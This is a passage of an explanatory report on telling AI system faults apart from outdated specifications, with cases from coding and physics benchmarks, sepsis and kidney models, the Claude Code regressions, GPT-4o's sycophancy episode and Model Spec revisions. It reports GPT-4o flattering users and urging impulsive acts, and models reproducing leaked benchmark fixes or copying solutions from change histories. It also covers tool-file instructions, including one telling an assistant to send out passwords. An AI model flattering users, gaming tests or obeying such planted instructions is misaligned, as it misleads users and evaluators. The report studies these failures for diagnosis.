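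To look more widely for tasks that had leaked into training data, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task for up to 15 turns. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the bug report and the fix, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another fix word for word. GPT-5 had seen the fixes and could have given the answers away, so a separate model checked whether it had done so in the strongest cases. The test shows that all three models had seen some of the tasks in training, but OpenAI didn't report how many tasks were affected or how much the leaks raised scores.

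SWE-bench Verified had some flaws from the start, had partly leaked, and was close to saturation, with the highest achievable score lowered by its own flaws. The tests wrongly marked down models that had fixed the bug in their own way and wrongly credited models that remembered the developers' fix, so both errors favoured models that had already seen the answers.

Others had noticed such problems before OpenAI. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) points out that peer-reviewed work had been warning about leaked tasks and wrong answers for years. He proposes that nobody publish a ranking without an audit trail, which would include the hidden requirements that the tests assume and a second score on any cleaner subset.

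### The replacement had the same faults

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which AI agents and human engineers then reviewed separately. In the agents' review, a researcher made the final decision and judged 200 tasks broken. In the human review, five engineers checked each task, and 249 were judged broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken overall.

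Some of these faults helped the models. In 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers' most common choice for the main problem was tests that let incomplete fixes pass, compared with 4.1% for the agents. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. Those solutions had leaked through the test environment, so keeping them out of the training data would not have prevented the copying.

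In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an outside auditor gives a somewhat lower estimate, that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. The auditor also says that the benchmark's maintainers did not reply to a report of the problem.

Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measured how such hidden requirements affected results on another coding benchmark, SWE-Milestone. In 25 of its 98 graded tasks, at least one test depended on a name or file path that the task didn't state and a model couldn't infer. Parts of the code with such a test failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. The affected parts might also have been harder, so Ding removed a single hidden name from the correct solution. In 126 of 128 cases, the tests then no longer compiled.

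Removing the affected tests changed some scores but left the ranking of the models much the same. A team that used SWE-Milestone only to choose the best model would therefore probably have chosen well, but it would have underestimated what that model could do. Ding also found that in four other benchmarks, the fault affected a third or more of the tasks when the descriptions came from release notes or a language model's summaries, and almost none when people had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests.

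### Physics answers that the models got right first

Experts' answer keys can also be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists, each with a numerical answer that a model couldn't easily guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The best system, GPT-6 Astra with tools and web search, at first seemed to fail several.

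One of these failures still counted in Astra's final score of 49 out of 50. The researchers discussed the others with the physicists who had contributed the problems. In each case, the physicist's own solution turned out to contain a subtle error, and Astra's answer matched the corrected solution. The paper doesn't say how many answers were corrected, so readers can't calculate how far the original key understated the score.

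These answers in the key were wrong from the start, and the researchers found them before publishing any results. They could easily have concluded that the model was wrong, since a reader who trusts the experts has no reason to check a failed answer. Checking takes more work when the model is less accurate. If a model fails 40 problems and three of the failures are errors in the key, someone has to recheck all 40 solutions to find those three.

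Changing a physics answer key after seeing a model's answers differs from the refund manager's mistake of writing a 45-day rule to match what the assistant did. A physicist can repeat the calculation and get a result that doesn't depend on who first proposed it, but no calculation can determine how long a refund limit should be.

Rechecking only the failures would still miss any mistake that the expert and the model both made, because the matching answer would count as correct. Such a shared mistake is unlikely with long numerical answers, unless both relied on the same faulty formula in the literature.

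Two problems also did not specify which mathematical conventions to use. An automatic check found this only after the final runs, and Chandra and colleagues then accepted the conventions the models had chosen. This comes closer to fitting the rule to the outputs, although a model can hardly be faulted for choosing a convention when the question doesn't specify one. The solution to the one problem that no model solved relies on a loose reading of some terms in the question, so the wording may partly explain that failure too.

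A larger audit found the same kind of problem in older physics tests. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong and decide whether the model, the grader, or the question and its official answer was at fault. On the three benchmarks that use public exercises and exams, the physicists blamed the model for only four of the 152 failures they examined.

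Many of the others came from automatic graders that didn't recognise equivalent formulas. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the official answer was the equivalent √6P/18. It penalised the form of a correct answer, as did the judge in the 2023 ChatGPT study that couldn't run code with formatting marks.

On one of the three benchmarks, PHYBench, this also distorted the ranking:

| Model | PHYBench score before the audit | Score after the audit |
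|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 89.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39.5% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5% | 90.2% |

Before the audit, GPT-5.6 Sol was 20 points behind Gemini. Afterwards it was slightly ahead, but with only 87 questions left, a difference this small is weak evidence of which model is better. Correcting the grader's errors showed that the test was close to saturation.

Some of the rise comes from how the audit chose questions. On four of the benchmarks, including PHYBench, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time and removed the flawed ones, so any flawed questions it had passed stayed in. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, while the number of questions fell from 202 to 116.

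CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems about the theory of solids and liquids, provides stronger evidence. Physicists kept 49 of the problems, repaired 29, and used the same grader before and after the revision. GPT-5.6 Sol's score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

### One sepsis model under three definitions

Expert groups in medicine publish new definitions with dates, so researchers can measure how a change of definition affects a model's score. In 2016, for example, the Sepsis-3 criteria moved the adult definition of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, away from signs of inflammation and towards organ damage. Other definitions have remained in use.

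Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a model from the health records company Epic on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts and nearby. The model ran in the background for almost six months in 2024, and clinicians never saw its predictions. The researchers then scored the same predictions under three definitions:

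| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on the quality of US hospitals | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

AUROC is the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, so random guessing scores 0.5. AUPRC summarises what share of the model's alarms are correct at different alarm thresholds, and it tends to be lower for rarer conditions. The model's AUROC is highest under SEP-1, and its AUPRC is highest under Sepsis-3.

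Nobody changed the model during the study, and weekly checks found no drift. A hospital that used SEP-1 in one report and the Adult Sepsis Event in the next would have recorded a fall in AUROC from 0.94 to 0.85 with the same model and the same patients. This is the comparison across a row in two-by-two rescoring. Results can also differ under a single definition, because each team has to turn it into code. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* (Cohen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) found that small variations in how researchers apply Sepsis-3 can have a large effect on predictive performance.

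The Massachusetts study doesn't show that any of the three definitions is out of date. SEP-1 still uses the older signs of inflammation, but US hospitals must report their results under it, so it is still the right criterion for a hospital that wants to improve those results.

### Was the first sepsis model wrongly blamed?

The Massachusetts hospitals tested version 2 of Epic's model. A dispute over version 1, which Epic released in 2018, was partly about how to define sepsis. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but researchers at the University of Michigan found 0.63 in 2021. According to NHLBI, the US government's heart and lung institute, the model missed 67% of the 2,552 hospital stays with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all stays.

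Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the start of each case to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the government's and ignored predictions made after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two sides define sepsis and its timing differently.

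That might suggest that the model was good and did poorly in the Michigan study only because the study used a different definition of sepsis from the model's. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) partly checked this in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They ran both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems and scored both under Sepsis-3. Across the health systems, AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 and from 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2, which did better in all four.

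A different definition gave version 1 nearly as low a score in one of the health systems, so the Michigan definition wasn't the only reason for its poor result. But the comparison favours version 2, because Epic had trained it on Sepsis-3 and each health system had tuned it to local data. The wide range of scores for version 1 also shows that the choice of hospital can matter as much as the choice of definition.

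Epic's original criterion appears to have been wrong for an early warning system from the start, because a model that learns to predict when clinicians recognise sepsis gets credit for telling them what they already know. Sepsis-3 had been available for two years when Epic released version 1, so the problem did not come from a later change in the definition. The Michigan results appeared three years after the release, and version 2 followed in November 2022. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

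The sepsis criteria for children come closer to having truly expired. According to *phoenix*, a paper on software for applying the new criteria, experts replaced the 2005 criteria in January 2024 and, as in adults, moved from inflammation to organ damage. But a definition that improves diagnosis can still be unsuitable for scoring alerts. *When Fever Hides Fire* points out that the new criteria identify organ damage that has already happened, and that an earlier alert may be a useful warning. If doctors then treat the child in time, the child may never meet the criteria, and the alert will count as a false alarm.

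### The kidney equation without race

The change in how doctors estimate kidney function affected millions of patients, but it is harder to say which fault the old criterion had. Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product. A 2009 equation for making this estimate included an adjustment for Black patients. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* describes how two US kidney organisations set up a task force in July 2020 to reconsider the use of race. After ten months, the task force recommended that all US laboratories immediately adopt a new equation that did not include race.

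*Updated US Prevalence Estimates for Chronic Kidney Disease Stage and Complications* calculates that the new equation for estimating kidney function moves more than 5 million US adults to a different disease stage. The share of Black adults with an estimate below 60, an important boundary for diagnosing kidney disease, rose from 7.1% to 9.9%. Among other adults it fell from 7.5% to 5.9%. The equation serves as the grader here, and replacing it changed the results even though the patients' kidneys and the written rule stayed the same. An automatic alert for estimates below 60 would have started flagging different patients on the day a laboratory switched equations.

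If the aim is the most accurate estimate, the old equation was not out of date, because it was as accurate in 2021 as in 2009. Researchers also disagree about whether removing race makes the estimates worse. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* contrasts one study, which found that an equation without race placed patients in the right stage about as often, with a modest bias, and another that found larger bias and lower accuracy. But the task force also considered the consequences for care and what mattered to patients. If people now want an equation that treats patients the same regardless of race, the need has changed. Someone who thinks medicine should never have used race in this way would say the old equation was wrong from the start.

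Outside the United States, the effect varied. Up to 29% of the patients in *When equations disagree* no longer met the criteria for kidney disease under the new equation, which could delay their diagnosis. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* found almost no change overall in who was classified as having the disease among 21,617 adults in Amsterdam. That study also counted people with too much protein in their urine, whose diagnosis doesn't depend on the equation. Its participants came from the general population, so fewer of them were probably near the boundary.

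A hospital that wants to compare its kidney alerts before and after the switch can recalculate the earlier estimates with the new equation, which needs only a patient's creatinine level, age and sex.

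## What investigations of misbehaving assistants found

Outsiders can rarely recheck a popular AI assistant themselves, so the most detailed accounts of misbehaviour come from the companies concerned. These companies know the most about the causes, but they choose what to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have each described an episode with enough dates and test results to work out where the mismatch came from.

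### Three causes behind the Claude Code complaints

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming assistant, which reads and edits a user's files and runs commands. In March and April 2026, many users complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models. Customers whose own programs called the models directly were not affected.

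| Change | Began | Ended | Who could notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Users who kept the default |
| Old reasoning deleted on every turn | 26 March | 10 April | Users who returned to a session after more than an hour |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Users of three models, including the new Opus 4.7 |

The effort setting controls how long the model thinks before it acts. In February, Anthropic set it to high for the new Opus 4.6 model, and some users complained that the model thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks. Anthropic made medium the default on 4 March and explained why in a message inside the product. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier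 to find, but most people left it on medium. After more complaints, Anthropic concluded that users wanted better answers by default and would rather choose lower effort for simple tasks.

This was a system change, but the software did what Anthropic intended. The mistake was in Anthropic's judgement of what users wanted, which served as an unwritten specification. It is debatable whether that judgement was wrong from the start. The February complaints were real, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the same people complained in March. If users with simple tasks disliked the waiting and users with hard tasks disliked the weaker answers, nobody's needs had changed, and either default would have annoyed someone. The people who stayed on medium may have been content, or they may never have looked at the setting.

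In a similar change on 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time at the Standard and Light settings because users seemed to prefer faster responses, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The same update unintentionally shortened thinking time at the Extended setting, and OpenAI corrected that error on 4 February. A user would have seen shorter thinking in both cases, and only someone who knew what OpenAI had meant to do could tell which reduction was a fault.

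The second Claude Code problem was a bug. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so that the model has access to the reasons for its earlier edits. When a user resumes a session after a long break, the stored copy of that history has expired and the service has to process everything again. To reduce this work, Anthropic decided to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. The code that shipped on 26 March also deleted it on every later turn, keeping only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, the code deleted even the reasoning from the current turn. Claude kept working, but it forgot things, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. Anthropic believes that the repeated deletions also explain why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

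Human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the faulty code. It caused trouble only in resumed sessions, and two unrelated changes hid it during testing, an internal experiment with message queues and a change to how the product displayed reasoning. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Whether resumed sessions are a corner case, as Anthropic calls them, depends on the user. Willison (2026), a developer commenting on Anthropic's post in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, says he has 11 such sessions open and estimates that he prompts more in them than in new ones. In terms of the pass-rate formula, the tests used a different mix of inputs from his.

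This change is the easiest of the three to classify. The code made many deletions where the design called for one, so the system did not conform to its specification. This could be disputed only by counting just the model as the system. One could then say that the model was the same and its inputs had changed, because it now received histories with the reasoning missing.

### The length limit and the 3% drop

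Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, so Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal tests showed no decline, and Anthropic released the change with the new model on 16 April.

The investigation into the earlier complaints then led Anthropic to test the prompt again. Engineers removed individual lines and ran a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April.

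Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks, the margin of error or the results of the other evaluations. If the evaluation had 500 tasks and the model passed about 80% of them, two independent runs with the same prompt would differ by up to about five percentage points 95% of the time, so a three-point drop could easily be chance. Using the same tasks for both prompts reduces this noise, and seeing the drop in two models makes chance less likely, but running a broader set of evaluations makes it more likely that at least one score falls by chance. The evidence was still good enough for the decision, because deleting one line had little downside.

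The classification depends on whether the prompt is treated as part of the program or as the specification. If it is part of the program, adding the line was a system change that made the system worse at writing code. Otherwise, the model may have followed the specification well, and the specification was wrong from the day Anthropic wrote it. Anthropic also says that the line caused the problem in combination with other prompt changes, so it may have been harmless on its own.

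### Why it looked like a general decline

For a user who kept the default effort and often returned to old sessions, Claude Code would have got worse on 4 March and again on 26 March, improved on 7 and 10 April, then got worse on 16 April. A user who chose high effort and always started new sessions would have noticed nothing until 16 April. Together, their complaints would look like a vague decline that came and went.

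Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the reports from the usual variation in user feedback. Its staff and evaluations did not reproduce the problems. However, its tests had shown slightly worse results for the effort setting, and the company had accepted them in exchange for speed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* is therefore not quite right to say that internal evaluations and staff use failed to catch any of the three issues.

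Some outside evidence supports Anthropic's explanation. InfoQ describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from reading first to editing first and that its reasoning had become shallower, which fits both lower effort and lost reasoning. The audit is useful because nobody had to grade the answers, although a change in the kind of work people did could also have affected the figures.

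Other outside reports go beyond what Anthropic has confirmed. Some users said that Claude Code passes tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than expected, which Anthropic does not discuss. One user reported that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after the announced removal. But the phrases this user quoted were not the 25-word and 100-word limits, so Anthropic may have removed those and left other requests for brevity. The success of the user's workaround is weak evidence that the limit had done harm, though InfoQ treats it as confirmation. The workaround targeted five faults at once, and there was no comparison without it.

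### GPT-4o and the clause nobody tested

A year earlier, OpenAI had released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model also endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed the problem, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

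The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. During training, OpenAI scores a model's responses with several "reward signals" and adjusts the model to produce more of what scores well. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI has not published a test of each change separately, so it is plausible but unconfirmed that the thumbs signal contributed.

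OpenAI's automated evaluations before release generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small share of users given the update with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no sycophancy evaluation. It released the update despite the testers' concerns because the evaluation and A/B test results were favourable.

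OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy. Its Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, and the version released on 11 April, two weeks before the update, has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic" (OpenAI, 2025). Under this section, the model should not change its factual answers to suit a user's opinion, and should give constructive criticism instead of acting like "a sponge that doles out praise". In one example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku that doesn't have the usual syllable pattern, and a reply that only praises the poem counts as a violation.

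So the system had changed, and the clause still described what OpenAI wanted. The A/B test measured what users liked at the time, which doesn't establish that they wanted something other than what the clause described. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, says that the company had relied too much on short-term feedback. A rule against flattery will look harmful if success is measured by thumbs-up ratings.

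The specification may also have been incomplete. The April clause mainly covers praise and agreement, and barely covers a user in a manic episode who wants encouragement. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on emotional reliance. It also added guidance on delusions and mania, under which models should acknowledge people's feelings without reinforcing false beliefs. OpenAI also says that many more people had come to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year before. This made flattery more dangerous, but it can't explain why the model became more flattering over two days in April.

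OpenAI could have tested part of the clause with pairs of questions. An evaluator asks the same factual question twice, with the user favouring a different answer each time, and counts how often the model changes its reply. Running this test on the old and new versions would have shown whether the update made the model more agreeable. It would not have measured how much the model encouraged impulsive acts, which needs longer conversations and a grader.

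A few weeks later, OpenAI's automated monitoring did detect a change in another model, o4-mini. On 6 June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update meant to improve the length of the model's responses, less than a week after releasing it, because the monitoring had found an increase in "content flags". OpenAI doesn't explain what the flags were for or how many were correct.

In March 2026, OpenAI published a set of tests meant to cover every policy section of the Model Spec that concerns text conversations. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts for 225 separate points, or fewer than three per point. Such a set makes it harder to forget a clause altogether, but two or three prompts could easily miss a moderate increase in flattery. Guo and Wolfe call it a low-resolution view and leave finer measurements to other tests.

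### When the rule changes and the response does not

As with the shop's refund limit, a rule change can make a previously wrong response correct. One revision of the Model Spec did this for instructions that a model finds while using a tool, such as text in a file or on a web page. Under the April 2025 version, a model must ignore such instructions unless someone with the authority to instruct it has explicitly told it to follow them. According to the release note for the 27 October 2025 version, models may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects.

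Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to get a program running. The assistant opens the program's instruction file, which says to run a setup script first, and runs it. The user never mentioned the file. A strict grader would mark this as a violation under the April text and as correct under the October text. (If the file told the assistant to send the user's passwords to a stranger, obeying would be wrong under both.)

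OpenAI calls the October revision a clarification, so the old verdict is debatable. The April text also told models to consider the intent behind an instruction, so a lenient grader might have passed the setup script even then. On that reading, OpenAI wanted the same thing in April and October, and the April wording was too strict from the start. Alternatively, the April rule may have suited a chatbot and become outdated as models began doing longer tasks with tools. The release note doesn't settle which reading is correct.

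The revision of 29 October 2026 raises a similar question. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces a reorganisation around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a change-log entry that moves the rule on controlling and reporting side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can explicitly override. A model that follows an order to delete files without reporting each deletion might therefore have broken the rule on 28 October but complied with it on 30 October. Mowshowitz also reports a Claude model's answer that the change makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. That may be right, since a user's permission could have satisfied the old rule.

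A better model can make a rule outdated too. The Model Spec used to advise models to show their work before answering hard problems that require calculation. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), newer models learn to do this in training, so they no longer need the advice. In August 2026, OpenAI removed what it called outdated guidance for models that predate such reasoning.

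These revisions make it harder to compare models over time. In Guo and Wolfe's tests, GPT-4o followed the Model Spec 72% of the time and the later GPT-5 Thinking 89%. They expect part of the increase to come from rule changes made since OpenAI trained the older models. OpenAI describes the effect as small but gives no figure. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI told models to follow the version they were trained on and ignore later ones, so grading GPT-4o by the 2026 rules doesn't show how well it followed the rules it was trained on. Anyone with the stored answers could grade them under both versions, as in two-by-two rescoring.

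A mismatch can appear even on the day a new version of the specification comes out. OpenAI says that it usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead of its current models. A model may therefore fail a new clause because OpenAI hasn't yet trained it to follow that clause, even though the model hasn't changed and the clause is neither wrong nor outdated.

### Which test would have found the cause soonest

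The cheapest useful test was different in each case:

| Case | Source of the mismatch | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Lower effort in Claude Code | A setting, chosen on a mistaken view of what users wanted | Give each default to a random group of users |
| Deleted reasoning in Claude Code | Code | Resume an idle session and inspect the next few requests |
| Length limit in Claude Code | Prompt | Remove the line and rerun a broad set of tasks |
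| Flattery in GPT-4o | Training | Vary the user's stated opinion and compare old and new versions |
| Tool instructions in the Model Spec | Written rule | Compare the texts, then grade the same response under both |

For Claude Code, Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that direct access to the models was unaffected, which ruled out a large group of causes. Sorting complaints by date, effort setting and time since the last message might then have separated problems caused by the deleted reasoning from those caused by the lower effort setting. Reports of forgetfulness should have clustered in resumed sessions. An ordinary replay of stored tasks could have missed the bug because it would not include the hour's pause that triggered the deletion.

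A randomized trial of the two effort settings would have needed a good measure of success. Thumbs-up ratings might favor fast answers, as they did flattery. Checking whether the code worked a week later would give better evidence but take longer.

### What users noticed

Users alerted the companies to the problems in both episodes. Anthropic says it was ultimately able to find and fix its problems because people used its feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online. Anthropic still took 34 days to restore the effort setting and 15 to fix the bug. OpenAI recognised its problem within about two days of completing the rollout. The GPT-4o update reached everyone at nearly the same time and had one obvious symptom, which probably made the complaints easier to interpret.

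User feedback also helped cause the problems. Anthropic lowered its model's reasoning effort after users complained about slow thinking, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' ratings. To find a cause, an investigator needs detailed reports of what went wrong in individual conversations, because total ratings show only what people liked on average.

Outsiders can't easily check how either company weighed these reports. According to Fortune coverage cited by InfoQ, some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's first response, which had implied that nothing was wrong. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposes that developers regularly publish how well their released models follow their specifications, along with any significant violations. Regular publication would at least provide data for months when nobody complained.

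Complaints also depend on someone watching the assistant's work. One Claude Code user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a person working with the assistant can see a drop in quality and correct it, but in an automated pipeline the fault may stay hidden until three tasks later.

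## Choosing between repairing the system and revising the specification

An organisation whose AI system no longer matches its specification can change the system, the specification or both. The tests described so far help it decide, but some give misleading results if another cause has not been ruled out, so their order matters.

The refund shop should do two things without waiting for the tests. It should run the January model several times on stored questions before the vendor retires it. It should also ask the refunds manager what the limit is now and when it changed, before the manager sees any of June's conversations.

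1. Check the grader. Every later test relies on grades, so a grader who has changed can spoil them all. This step includes comparing the January and June marking guides.
2. Replay stored questions through the old and new versions. This has to come before the data analysis because the methods for dividing up a loss assume that the same model answered in both months.
3. Examine the data. The shop can now see which kinds of question have become more common and which ones fail more often.
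4. Rescore under both rules. This needs an approved new rule and a second round of grading, but only where the two rules could disagree. In the refund example, that is 155 of the 2,000 conversations.
5. Examine the purpose. Results can take months to appear, and this step should test the new rule as well as the old one.

If people may be getting hurt, the organisation should limit the harm before diagnosing the cause, for example by passing the affected cases to staff. It also shouldn't stop at the first cause it finds. A shop that traced only one point of an eight-point drop to foreign customers would leave the other seven points unexplained.

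### Which results point to which cause

| Results | Cause they support | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor scores have moved, and the drop disappears when one grader marks both months | The grader changed | Correct the grader and mark both months again |
| The new version does worse on stored questions, by more than repeat runs of the old one differ | The system changed | Go back to the old version or repair the new one |
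| The replay shows no loss, and each kind of question passes as often as before, but hard kinds are more common | The inputs changed | Extend the system to handle them |
| The replay shows no loss and the policy is the same, but the right answer to some questions has changed | A fact about the world changed | Find the fact and give the system access to it |
| The score falls under the old rule but not under an independently approved new one | The specification is outdated | Revise the rule and its tests |
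| The system obeys the rule, but people don't get the result they need | The specification is outdated, or was wrong from the start | Find out when the results became poor, then revise the rule |
| The score falls under both rules, but less under the new one | Mixed: an outdated rule, plus a worse system or harder inputs | Revise the rule, then diagnose the rest |
| The new model and the new help pages lower the score only in combination | Mixed: the two changes interact | Change whichever one the organisation controls |
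| The replay's margin of error includes both no change and a serious loss | Undecided | Replay more conversations while the old version is available |
| The new behaviour fits a sensible rule that nobody has approved | Undecided | Ask the person with authority, and keep the old rule on record meanwhile |

### The refund example resolved

If the shop's anchor scores have not changed, the graders are still applying the 30-day rule consistently, and most of the eight-point drop comes from that rule being out of date. The 70 late refunds found in the rescoring account for seven of the eight points.

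The data analysis also gives 70. Excluding the one point due to the change in mix, the losses within the two groups are 18 domestic and 52 foreign conversations. The shop can list these failures to confirm that they are the late refunds.

That leaves very little for the model update to explain, and the replay was too small to show whether the update did any harm. If verdicts keep changing on 4% of conversations, the shop would need to replay about 3,100 conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point loss. It may reasonably decide that this isn't worth the effort.

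The shop should therefore put 45 days into its policy, prompt and marking guide, and keep the new model. The change also passes the purpose test, because a foreign customer whose parcel takes three weeks now has 24 days to decide instead of nine, which meets the shop's goal of at least two weeks. The system still needs some repair, because 75 of June's conversations fail even under the new rule.

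If nobody had authorised the 45-day limit, the 70 refunds would be mistakes. The shop would need to correct the help page and have the assistant take the limit from approved terms. The shop might still owe refunds to customers who bought while the page listed 45 days. The manager could also decide that 45 days is a better limit and adopt it from then on, but that wouldn't make the earlier refunds correct.

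### Evidence that the need has changed

A system's behaviour alone can't justify a new specification. In the reference model introduced at the start, anyone can make a system conform (M ∧ P ⇒ S) by rewriting S to describe what the system already does. The new S may still be inadequate, because adequacy (W ∧ S ⇒ R) depends on R, which depends on what people need.

Evidence of a changed need should be independent of the behaviour it might be used to excuse. One check is whether the evidence would exist if the system had behaved differently. Minutes of a 2 June meeting that set the limit at 45 days pass this test, as does a new consumer law. Both also show when the new rule takes effect.

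Measured outcomes can also pass the test. The courier's records show that the old rule gives foreign customers only nine days with their goods, whatever the assistant decides. This is evidence that the rule serves customers badly, but it doesn't determine whether the limit should be 40 days or 60.

Reports from the people affected can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. A complaint that a parcel took three weeks describes a customer's need, and the shop can check whether the delivery was that slow. Ratings of the assistant's answers are weaker evidence because they are reactions to the behaviour being evaluated. Thumbs-up ratings, for example, may have helped make GPT-4o overly flattering.

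The person who approves the new rule should be responsible for refunds, and should not be someone whose work looks better if the rule changes. The assistant and the team that maintains it can propose an amendment, but neither should approve it. A useful record includes the old and new wording, the reason for the change, the effective date and the tests that have to change with the rule. In a small shop where one person does everything, an outsider can at least check the reason.

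### Excusing faults and enforcing harmful rules

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how people can gradually come to accept a fault. Her subject is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers had not expected hot gas to erode them. Engineers found erosion after a flight in 1981, studied it and judged the risk acceptable. As more flights returned safely with damaged rings, the damage came to seem normal. A joint failed during the 1986 launch, on an unusually cold morning.

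Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the people involved mostly followed their procedures and believed they were acting safely. Each decision seemed reasonable given the one before, so the standard could slip without anyone knowingly breaking a rule.

A team that maintains an AI system can slip in the same way. Suppose the refund assistant's pass rate falls to 86% because of real mistakes, and the shop lowers its target from 90% to 85% because "that's what these models do". If the rate later falls to 81%, the shop could use the same argument to lower the target to 80%. To keep the slide visible, the shop can keep scoring a sample under the original rule and target. It can also review its past amendments, and if every one loosened a rule soon after the system started to break it, someone outside the team should review the reasons.

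Enforcing an outdated rule does harm too. If the shop had treated the June drop as a fault and made the assistant refuse late refunds again, it would have denied money owed to about 70 customers per 1,000 conversations, or 1,400 customers a month at 20,000 conversations a month. Human staff might have noticed that the rule was out of date and made exceptions, but an assistant repaired to follow the rule would have refused nearly all of these customers. The repair would also have looked successful, because the pass rate would have returned to about 93%.

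### Acting before the cause is certain

An organisation often has to act before it knows which side is wrong, and the two possible mistakes rarely cost the same. Let p be the probability that the old rule is outdated, a the cost of following it if it is, and b the cost of departing from it if it is still right. Departing from the rule has the lower expected cost when

p · a > (1 − p) · b, or p > b / (a + b)

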